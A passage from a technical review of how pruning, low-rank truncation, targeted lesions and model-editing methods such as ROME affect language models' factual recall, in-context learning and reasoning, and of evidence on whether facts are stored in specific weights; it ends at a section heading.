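The cleanest design tests the same damaged model on two versions of each question. In the closed-book version, the prompt contains only the question, such as "Who owns Beats Music?", and the model has to answer from its parameters. In the open-book version, the prompt also includes a passage that states the answer. The experimenter increases the damage until each score has fallen by a fixed share, such as 5 percent of its starting value (from 60 to 57). A model that can no longer read a question or phrase a reply will fail both versions, so if the closed-book score falls much earlier, the likely cause is a loss of recall.

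### Recall and use of context under pruning

Jin and colleagues used this design in 2023 on OPT models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, LLaMA models with 13 and 33 billion, and two versions of Pythia-12B. They removed weights mainly with SparseGPT and repeated the key tests with Wanda. Besides closed-book and open-book questions, they used two kinds of task in which remembered facts don't help. In the overriding task, the model has to repeat a made-up answer from a passage. In the function-learning tasks, the prompt lists 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label determined by a randomly generated rule. The model then has to label a new set of numbers.

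The table shows how many weights SparseGPT could remove before average accuracy in the OPT and LLaMA models fell by more than 5 percent.

| Task | Test | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA, 881 questions with short passages | 50% |
| Open-book | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Overriding | DisentQA | 70% |
| Function learning | Straight boundary | 60% |
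| Function learning | Small neural network | 60% |
| Function learning | Decision tree | 70% |

General disruption probably does not explain why recall fails early. At 30 percent sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen only from 6.6 to 6.8. At 60 percent it was 10.0, yet the models could still use information in the prompt.

The abilities failed in the same order with Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights unchanged, but the gaps were smaller. The sparsity limits were 30 percent for closed-book TriviaQA, 40 percent for the open-book version and 50 percent for function learning. In the Pythia models they were 20, 30 and 50 percent. Sparsity rose in steps of 10 points, so in both cases only one step separates closed-book from open-book questions.

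The figures for function learning probably overstate its robustness. Two of the three tasks have only two labels, so guessing scores 50 percent. If the intact model scores 55, a relative fall of 5 percent removes more than half of its margin over guessing. To rule out that the tasks were simply easy, Jin and colleagues used eight numbers per example instead of four. The limit for the straight boundary then rose from 60 to 80 percent, although at 80 percent LLaMA-13B's perplexity was nine times its normal value. Making a task harder shouldn't let the model tolerate more damage, so the limit probably rose because the intact scores were closer to chance and had less room to fall.

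Pruning improved OPT-30B's accuracy on the overriding task by up to 9.7 percent, perhaps because a weakened memory of the real answer interferes less with the made-up one. If so, the 70 percent limit partly reflects the loss of recall and overstates how well the models use context.

Jin and colleagues also pruned attention and feed-forward layers separately in LLaMA-13B. Removing 60 percent of the feed-forward weights reduced TriviaQA accuracy by 14 percent more than removing 60 percent of the attention weights, while both harmed function learning to a similar degree. But LLaMA-13B has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so the feed-forward pruning removed about twice as many weights.

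### Smaller models as a check

Pruning puts a model into states that never arose in training, and the pruning method might happen to spare some abilities. A smaller model trained separately avoids both problems. If it, like the pruned model, is worse at recall than at using context, the pattern can't be a side effect of pruning.

The OPT family suits this comparison because its developers trained every size on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5 percent on both TriviaQA and WebQuestions. On the open-book tests, a model with 6.7 billion parameters scored within 5 percent of the largest one. Recall therefore depends on model size more than reading does, at least in this family. This comparison doesn't show that the two kinds of question are equally difficult, because the same questions may be hard for both small and pruned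 models.

### Reasoning in newer models

Later studies disagree about whether knowledge or reasoning fails first. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that question answering collapses in almost every model once 40 to 50 percent of the weights are gone, and says this is because it lacks the redundancy that reasoning has. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports the opposite. After pruning with Wanda removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the model kept 84 percent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 percent on reasoning tests.

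Answer format explains part of this difference. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple-choice, so their scores include lucky guesses. The table shows scores on one of these tests, MMLU, corrected for chance, beside scores on GSM8K, a set of math problems on which guessing earns almost nothing. All the models in the table had half their weights removed. The 2:4 pattern removes two of every four neighboring weights.

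| Model and pruning | MMLU kept, uncorrected | MMLU kept, corrected | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 2:4 | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda 2:4 | 76% | 63% | 45% |

Math still tends to fail first, but by a smaller margin, and in two of the five rows the difference nearly disappears.

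Guessing can make a lost ability look robust. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) describes performance as stable on PAWS, a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy stays around 44 percent as sparsity rises, then reaches 55.75 percent at 80 percent sparsity. The two figures add up to almost 100 percent, as they would if the model always gave one answer at lower sparsity and always gave the other at 80 percent.

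Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, a Qwen3-4B model that had lost about 45 percent of its weights scored 44.4 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU but only 2.1 percent on FreebaseQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Both tests measure knowledge, so how robust knowledge appears can depend on the question format.

Answer format doesn't fully explain which abilities fail first. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested a pruned Qwen3-8B on GSM8K math problems and on closed-book questions with open-ended answers. At 70 percent sparsity, the math score had dropped from 87.6 to 28.1 percent, while factual recall declined more gradually. The model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step of the problem.

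Long solutions are fragile because one mistake can ruin them. If damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 90 percent, accuracy falls by 9 points on one-step questions but from 90 to 35 percent on ten-step problems. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) finds this kind of contrast in several model families. Pruning sharply lowers scores on GSM8K but only mildly lowers scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a text continues. A damaged model may also get stuck in a loop and never finish, which scores zero even if it could have solved the problem. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) finds that pruned reasoning models fell into repetitive loops more often as sparsity rose, reaching roughly three to six times the normal rate at 70 percent sparsity.

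*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of reasoning in versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, FOLIO tests logical deduction, and MuSiQue consists of questions that require combining several facts, given here without supporting text. The table gives scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

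| Damage | AIME | FOLIO | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 79.8 | 13.3 |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 23.3 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| Rounded to three bits (GPTQ) | 46.7 | 71.8 | 4.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. The FOLIO results fit this conclusion, but the AIME results don't, since pruning lowered the model's AIME score by a larger percentage than its MuSiQue score. Rounding is also a problem for the conclusion, because it removes no weights yet lowered the MuSiQue score at least as much as pruning did. The MuSiQue scores are so low that the two-point difference between pruning and rounding may be due to chance, but both methods caused a large drop from 13.3.

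The label "reasoning" covers tasks that fail at different levels of damage. A model can still apply a rule stated in the prompt after damage that leaves it unable to do long calculations.

### Removing weight directions that few texts use

Pruning methods are designed to spare the parameters a model needs most. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead designed a lesion to remove memorized text, then checked what else the model had lost (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

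Their method uses loss curvature, the quantity behind some of the importance scores described earlier, but averages it over many texts. For a single memorized passage, the loss rises steeply in a few directions, because a small change to the weights in those directions breaks the exact wording. But these directions differ from passage to passage. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest has an average of only 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 5 for every text has an average of 5. Low average curvature therefore marks directions that matter for few texts, even if they matter a great deal for those few.

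Computing the full curvature matrix of a large model is impossible in practice, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each feed-forward matrix $W$, record the inputs it receives and the gradients of the loss at its outputs.
2. Find the main directions of the inputs, $v_j$, and of the gradients, $u_i$. Let $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ be the average squared size of the inputs and gradients along them.
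3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of pieces, each linking one input direction to one output direction:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{average curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i\mu_j$$

4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the others.

In OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept 60 percent of the total curvature in the gate and up matrices of layers 23 to 25. They chose these layers based on how well the edit suppressed a set of memorized passages, then tested the edit on different passages. The table shows some of the results.

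| Ability | Test | Intact | Edited | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting text | Passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting text | Historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Closed-book recall | PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Closed-book recall | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Open-book questions | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
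| Logic | Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The edit raised the model's perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. On a test of pure multistep arithmetic, the edited model kept only 40 percent of its original score. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, it repeated the intact model's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with a mask trained to suppress particular passages. The mask raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but left GSM8K at 61.0 and TriviaQA at 76.6. Damage of this severity therefore does not always impair arithmetic and recall. On a test of adjective order, the mask lowered the score from 77.2 to 58.8, while the edit lowered it only to 72.8. Together, these results form a double dissociation, though it relies on one of the largest differences among 27 subtests. The mask also worked less well on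 passages outside its training set, and the model could still recite 60 percent of the historical quotations.

It is unclear why arithmetic suffers so much. The model may have memorized many sums as facts, or it may have a precise procedure for calculating that few texts use. Low average curvature can't distinguish between the two, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't claim that the edit erases memories permanently, since further training may restore them.

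### When removing part of a matrix improves answers

The edited OLMo model got better at Boolean expressions, and some pruned models got better at open-book questions. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found a larger improvement with a method they call LASER, which uses low-rank truncation to keep the strongest patterns in a matrix and discard the weak ones. They tried different matrices, layers and amounts of truncation on a fifth of the questions, picked the best setting, and tested it on the rest.

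Truncating a single feed-forward matrix raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual completions, from 13.1 to 24.0 percent. Most of the truncations that helped were in later layers, while truncating early feed-forward layers did harm. The newly correct answers were mostly facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. Llama-2's accuracy on CounterFact rose only from 35.6 to 37.6 percent. On HotPotQA, a set of questions with longer answers, truncation made almost no difference to either model.

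The facts must have been in GPT-J already, because truncation adds no information. When the intact model got these questions wrong, it often produced a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak patterns, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language in place of French. The researchers suggest that the weak patterns interfere with the right answer, and that removing them lets the model produce it.

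Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, investigated where this competition comes from. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger symbol came before a fixed filler half the time, and otherwise before a symbol that varied between sequences. The full model learned to predict the filler about half the time. With its second feed-forward layer removed, it predicted the right symbol for the sequence with a probability of about 98 percent. The feed-forward layer can learn to predict the filler quickly because the filler follows the trigger in every sequence. Attention learns more slowly to find the right symbol, which requires looking back through the sequence.

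Something similar happens in Pythia-1B. Given "Madrid is located in", the intact model assigns a probability of 49.9 percent to "the" and 7.9 percent to "Spain". Truncating its feed-forward weights lowers "the" to 2.7 percent and raises "Spain" to 30.0 percent. The intact model's full continuation is "the north of Spain", so a test that scores only the next token marks the answer wrong even though it names the right country. Chen and colleagues note that the intact model also produces "Spain" when "the country of" is added to the prompt.

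With one worked example in the prompt, truncation raised the GSM8K math score of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 56.0 to 66.1 percent. With eight examples, truncation lowered Phi-3's score slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0 to 53.8 percent. Some of the one-example improvement therefore probably comes from steering the model toward the expected kind of answer, which a clearer prompt may also do.

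LASER recovers rare facts while the curvature edit loses them, but differences in method may explain this. Sharma and colleagues chose the truncation that gave the most correct answers, and Merullo and colleagues chose the edit that best suppressed recitation. LASER also removes patterns that are weak in the matrix, but the curvature edit can keep such a pattern if it matters to many texts.

### Do facts take up more parameters than skills?

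Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, while a small set of general-purpose parameters may be enough to learn from examples in any prompt. The OPT comparison supports this, since a smaller model has fewer parameters for storing facts.

The pruning results are weaker support, because they measure how fragile an ability is instead of how many parameters it uses. If each fact depended on ten weights and disappeared when any one of them was lost, zeroing a random 5 percent of the weights would destroy about 40 percent of the facts. If each fact also had an independent second copy, the same damage would destroy only about 16 percent, although the facts would take up twice as many parameters. A fragile ability may therefore use fewer parameters than a robust one.

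Facts could also look fragile because the tests of factual recall are harder than the other tests. The best evidence against this explanation is TriviaQA in the curvature experiment, where the intact model did about equally well without the Wikipedia page (78 percent) and with it (76 percent). After the damage, its score fell 13 points without the page and 4 points with it. Still, the model may give much higher probability to answers that it copies from a page, and that alone would let those answers survive more damage.

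Another explanation is that a trivia test contains many facts the model has barely learned. Nearly every training text gives a model practice in using context, but few mention the head of a particular company. Merullo and colleagues sorted facts roughly by how often the subject and answer appear together in training data. Damaging the model reduced accuracy on company CEOs by 78 percent but hardly changed accuracy on countries' largest cities. Well-known facts can thus be as robust as logic. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't rule out this explanation, because a smaller model may also fail to learn the rarest facts.

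The texts used for pruning can also favor some abilities. SparseGPT and Wanda decide which weights to remove by running sample texts through the model. Any sample exercises the ability to read a prompt, but it may contain none of the tested facts. Von Rad and colleagues report that choosing sample texts to suit the task improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50 percent. In *OBC-Prune* (2026), the choice of texts also affected answer length. A small reasoning model that normally used 4,072 tokens per math problem used 19,714 after half its weights were pruned using web text, but 8,101 when the pruning data came from a method designed for reasoning.

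Retraining after pruning also biases the comparison. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), pruned models, most of them retrained on GSM8K, did reasonably well on GSM8K problems but often gave nonsensical answers to science and common-sense questions.

Which abilities fail first also depends on the rule for choosing which weights to remove. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed feed-forward neurons from two small Llama models. Knowledge and math scores fell, but the 1-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score rose from 10.4 to 15.2 percent after it lost 40 percent of these neurons. This happened only when Martra ranked neurons by the range of their weights. With three other ranking rules, removing just 10 percent of the neurons ruined the model.

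Random zeroing uses no sample texts or ranking rules, so it avoids the biases they introduce. An experimenter could zero parameters at random, then test the model on facts that are common in the training data and on open-book questions that the intact model answers with the same log-odds. If recall of the facts still failed first, difficulty, rarity and the pruning data could not be the reason.

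## Testing whether a fact is stored in one place

A model that completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" must get the answer from its parameters. Suppose an experimenter zeroes a few thousand of them and the model says "English" instead. Before concluding that the model stored the fact there, the experimenter has to establish four things:

1. The model fails in every phrasing. If it still completes "Angela Merkel grew up speaking" correctly, the lesion has only blocked one way of asking.
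2. It keeps other facts, including close neighbors such as Emmanuel Macron's mother tongue and Merkel's profession.
3. Random lesions of the same size leave the answer intact.
4. The model has no other route to the answer, such as a second copy of the fact.

The fourth condition is especially hard to meet here, because a model can predict Merkel's mother tongue from the stored fact that she was chancellor of Germany. A birth date would make a better test, since little else stored in the model would reveal it.

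The Merkel example comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). Other researchers tested different facts, so applying their methods to Merkel is only an illustration.

### Knowledge neurons

The strongest claim of local storage is that a handful of neurons express each fact. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a feed-forward layer computes between its up and down matrices. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such neurons in the 12-layer version of BERT, which fills in blanks in text and has 3,072 neurons per layer.

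They scored each neuron by raising its value from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and adding up the effect on $P$, the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{score} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

If nothing else changes, the score equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from setting only that neuron to zero. If "German" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08.

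For Merkel, the experimenter would compute these scores for several phrasings of the question and keep the neurons that score at least a fifth of the maximum. Some of those respond to the wording, so the experimenter would keep only the ones that recur in most phrasings. Dai and colleagues did this for 27,738 facts and found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average was between two and five, so that number isn't evidence of local storage. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09.

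Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29 percent. Silencing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by 1.5 percent. But if a correct answer such as "German" started with a probability of 0.60, a 29 percent fall would only lower it to 0.43, and it would probably still be the model's first choice.

These tests changed activations. Dai and colleagues zeroed weights only when erasing whole relations. They took the 20 neurons that recurred most often across a relation's facts and zeroed each one's weights in the down matrix. Erasing the place-of-birth relation raised perplexity by 107 percent on that relation and 1 percent on the others. Erasing citizenship raised it by 37 percent on that relation and 4 percent on the others. The damage was fairly selective, but it targeted a type of fact rather than a single fact.

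In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They searched BERT for neurons that influence whether it chooses a singular form ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). The same neuron turned up for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Silencing it lowered the likelihood of plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which has no grammatical number and only tends to appear before plural nouns. They conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words occur together rather than knowledge.

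The same neurons could also store facts, so the grammar result doesn't rule out local storage. A more serious objection is that the neurons have little effect. Silencing them reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases, depending on model and test set.

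*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found the opposite effect in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, where silencing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. By the formula, silencing a high-scoring neuron on its own should lower that probability, so the rise must come from interactions among the neurons or from a difference in scoring. Many of the same neurons were among the top 20 for nearly every prompt, and Balogh argues that they route information that attention has already supplied. The test covered only one layer and 20 prompts, so it is weak evidence about knowledge neurons elsewhere.

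### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing in 2022, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find which activations carry a fact. An experimenter would add noise to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", then see which restored vectors bring back "German". Choe and colleagues later used this noise-and-restore test.

In a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at this token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store facts about the subject. (As Choe and colleagues found, this pattern depends on the model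 family.)

Tracing disturbs activations and leaves every parameter unchanged, so Meng and colleagues tested their inference by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats a down matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the model say that Merkel's mother tongue is French, an experimenter would follow these steps:

1. Record the layer's intermediate values at the last token of "Angela Merkel" in about 50 different contexts. Their average is the key $k$.
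2. Search for an output $v$ that would make the model answer "French" while barely changing how it continues "Angela Merkel is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns $v$ for $k$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how the layer's intermediate values vary together in ordinary text, and using it helps protect other memories. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix, the output for an input perpendicular to $k$ does not change, and an input of the same length as $k$ with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it gets a tenth of the change that $k$ gets.

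Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such edits, one at a time. The table shows how often the new answer was more likely than the old one, and how often similar subjects kept their correct answer.

| GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

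ROME nearly meets the first two conditions, but it writes a fact instead of removing one. An edit can change the model's answer without removing the original fact. Suppose six early layers each add 1 point to the score of "German". An edit to a later layer that adds 10 points to "French" changes the answer but leaves all six contributions in place.

The edits also generalize less well than the table suggests. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". On larger test sets, ROME also scored much lower on synonyms and reversed statements than on the edited prompts.

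### Tracing doesn't predict where an edit works

If ROME succeeds because it overwrites a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Tracing located many of these facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6. In that layer, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

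Hase and colleagues then tried to predict how successful each edit would be. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

A ceiling effect accounts for part of this. ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making its correct answer unlikely. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation. Much of the variation was therefore still unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

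In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) similarly report that restoring activations was of limited use for choosing which layers to edit in a 31-million-parameter model that they trained entirely on artificial facts.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, but not where one can best change its answer. Their results don't refute local storage, since a fact could be stored in one layer and still be easy to override from another. But they do mean that successfully editing a layer with ROME is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

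### Lesions that remove a group of facts

Bayazit and colleagues used actual lesions and met more of the conditions. They used the learned masks described earlier to search for "knowledge-critical subnetworks", the smallest sets of weights whose removal suppresses the target facts without impairing the model's handling of other facts and ordinary text. A typical target was a group of 11 to 19 statements such as "a cafe is a restaurant". An experimenter could use this method to test whether Merkel's mother tongue is stored in one place by training the mask on that fact alone and using other people's languages as the facts to preserve.

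On average, the masks removed about 1.4 percent of the weights in the upper half of the layers, the only weights eligible for removal. Bayazit and colleagues report this as a sparsity of about 98.6 percent, meaning the share of weights kept. In the smallest GPT-2, the masks removed roughly 600,000 weights, or more than 40,000 for each target fact.

The table shows the average changes in perplexity in this model for seven groups of facts.

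| | Before damage | Learned mask | Random mask of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts | 162.4 | +590.9 | +24.3 |
| Other facts | 73.2 | −0.2 | +14.6 |
| Ordinary text | 37.7 | +0.5 | +2.2 |

The learned mask harmed the target facts far more than the random mask did, and harmed everything else less. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 253 to 5,589 percent across the four sizes of GPT-2.

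The evidence on phrasing is weaker. Bayazit and colleagues tested three groups of facts in 20 phrasings that they hadn't used to train the masks. Perplexity on the target facts rose by between 492 and 916, which is similar to the other increases. But the relative rise was only about a fifth, compared with more than a tripling in the original phrasing, because the intact model already did badly on the new phrasings, with an average perplexity of 3,231.

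When Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts with different random seeds, any two masks shared only 3 to 4 percent of their combined weights. This overlap is small, though higher than the roughly 0.7 percent expected from random masks of the same size. Removing only the weights that three masks had in common raised perplexity on the target facts by just 8.

If deleting any one of several nearly separate sets of weights disables the same fact, the fact depends on many weights at once. The masks may also work partly by interference, if training selects deletions that unbalance the remaining signals so that they overwhelm the answer.

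Researchers can also choose which weights to damage by their similarity to a word's embedding. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the incoming weights of each feed-forward neuron with the embedding of "CEO" and zeroed the closest matches. In OPT-6.7B, zeroing 2 percent of the neurons' incoming weights this way reduced the score on questions about company CEOs to 7.2, compared with 86.6 after random lesions of the same size. The score on questions about national capitals stayed at 100.

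That is an impressive dissociation, but neurons whose incoming weights resemble "CEO" are likely to respond to that word. Damaging them may disrupt how the model processes the question while leaving the facts about who runs each company intact. Asking "Who runs Apple?" would help distinguish this from a loss of the facts themselves. A Merkel lesion that targeted weights close to the word "language" would have the same problem.

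### Several routes to one fact

A lesion can also fail to remove a fact because the model can retrieve it elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues looked for alternative routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each. They changed only activations, at the tokens that name the subject:

1. Copy the vectors for "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, so that nothing more can happen to them. Find the earliest layer from which the model still answers "German". In their example, this is layer 9.
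2. Run the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which produces "English", and save the vectors for "Bill Gates".
3. Feed Merkel's initial vectors directly into a later layer and use Gates's vectors in the layers between. After a jump to layer 5, the model answers "English", so the jump skipped something necessary. After a jump to layer 4, it answers "German".
4. Continue from layer 4, always taking the longest jump that works (here, to layer 8), until the vectors need no further processing.
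5. Search again without the limit of layer 9, which allows the model to finish later and may reveal a different path.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most paths contained several layers, so a single layer was rarely enough. In about a third of cases, Hochman and colleagues could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They conclude that models store facts across many layers, with considerable redundancy. They also suggest that tracing and editing disagree because retrieving a fact may take several steps, and an edit may work at any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

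A model with two paths to a fact doesn't necessarily store two copies of it. The second path only has to differ from the first, so they may share layers, including one that holds the fact. The model may also have inferred the answer from something else. For example, CounterFact, the source of these prompts, includes the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, which a model can infer from the name. The second path for the Merkel prompt may likewise start from her connection with Germany.

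Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the later path when nobody interferes. The path's position also depends on the method, since the second paths ended three to four layers later when they filled the skipped layers with the subject's own earlier vectors instead of another person's. A lesion study could test the redundancy more directly by training a mask on the early layers alone, removing the masked weights, and checking whether the model can still retrieve the fact through the later layers.

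### Experts that matter for one question

In a mixture-of-experts model, an experimenter can switch off whole experts, but finding the right ones among thousands is difficult. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) uses the fact that models often answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others.

They asked each question in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the test set, and recorded how heavily the model used each expert. After subtracting each expert's average use in that language, they looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly. They excluded the first and last layers, as well as experts heavily involved in many questions, and selected at most 25 experts per question. They then switched these off by giving them the lowest score in the router, so the model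 used other experts instead.

The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those selected for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those selected for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row matters most because it shows that the selected experts aren't simply needed for trivia in general. But Bandarkar and colleagues used the same translations to select the experts and to test them, so some experts may be tied to particular wordings. The effect could be smaller on new translations.

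The lesions removed an average of 20 experts in GLM-4.5-Air, about 0.35 percent of the total. These experts contain roughly 350 million of the model's 106 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the smallest GPT-2, so the lesions were less local than the percentage makes them sound. Even so, only 69 of 381 questions became unanswerable in every language.

Switching off experts in GLM-4.5-Air also corrected 3.9 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 2 percent from ordinary variation between runs. Bandarkar and colleagues think this suggests that the model can reach an answer in a different way. If so, some correct answers may have stayed correct for the same reason, and the 48 percent would understate how much the model normally relies on these experts.

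The method works only for facts that the model gets wrong in some languages, because it needs wrong answers to compare with the right ones. The lesions were much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80 percent of the languages. A large model can probably name Merkel's mother tongue in nearly every language it can read, which would leave few or no wrong answers for the comparison. Results for obscure facts may not carry over to famous ones, which appear in many more contexts in the training data.

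### Erased or only out of reach?

A wrong answer after damage can mean that the information is gone or that the model can no longer retrieve it. The clearest examples of the second case come from unlearning, in which researchers retrain a model to make it forget something, and Iofinova and Alistarh describe several. Lynch and colleagues used creative questioning to show that a model others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books retained a lot of knowledge about them. Kotha and colleagues recovered seemingly forgotten knowledge by translating the prompts into another language. Hong and colleagues found that this kind of training often just suppresses the answer in the last layer.

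A lesion that zeroes weights may destroy more than unlearning, which adjusts many weights slightly, but rephrasing the question is just as necessary after a lesion. To test whether a model still knows Merkel's native language, an experimenter could ask in French, offer a choice of languages, or ask which of several politicians grew up speaking German. If the model answers any one of these correctly at a rate clearly above chance, it hasn't lost the information. Failure on all of them is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because another prompt might have worked.

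Brief retraining is a stronger test, and Bayazit and colleagues report some results from it. They trained a mask to remove facts relevant to 363 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, then retrained the smallest GPT-2 on other questions from the same collection. The table shows its accuracy on the 363 questions, where guessing scores 20 percent.

| Part retrained | No lesion | Random lesion | Learned lesion |
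|---|---|---|---|
| Output head only | 37.2 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 48.7 | 46.9 | 44.7 |
| All remaining weights | 42.8 | 45.2 | 39.2 |

After the lesion, the model did barely better than guessing when retraining could change only the output head, but it recovered most of the lost performance when retraining could change more of the model. The retraining may have reconnected knowledge that had survived the lesion, or the model may have learned the missing facts, or better ways of guessing, from the new questions.

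Two precautions would help separate recovery from new learning. One is to retrain the damaged model on facts that don't reveal the deleted one. If Merkel's birth date was deleted, for example, these could be the birth dates of other politicians. If the model then gives her date correctly, the date must have survived the damage. The other precaution is to compare how quickly the model learns the deleted fact and an invented fact of the same kind. If it relearns Merkel's birth date after 5 training steps but needs 50 to learn a made-up date for a made-up politician, some trace of the real date, or of facts related to it, probably survived.

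### What counts as storage

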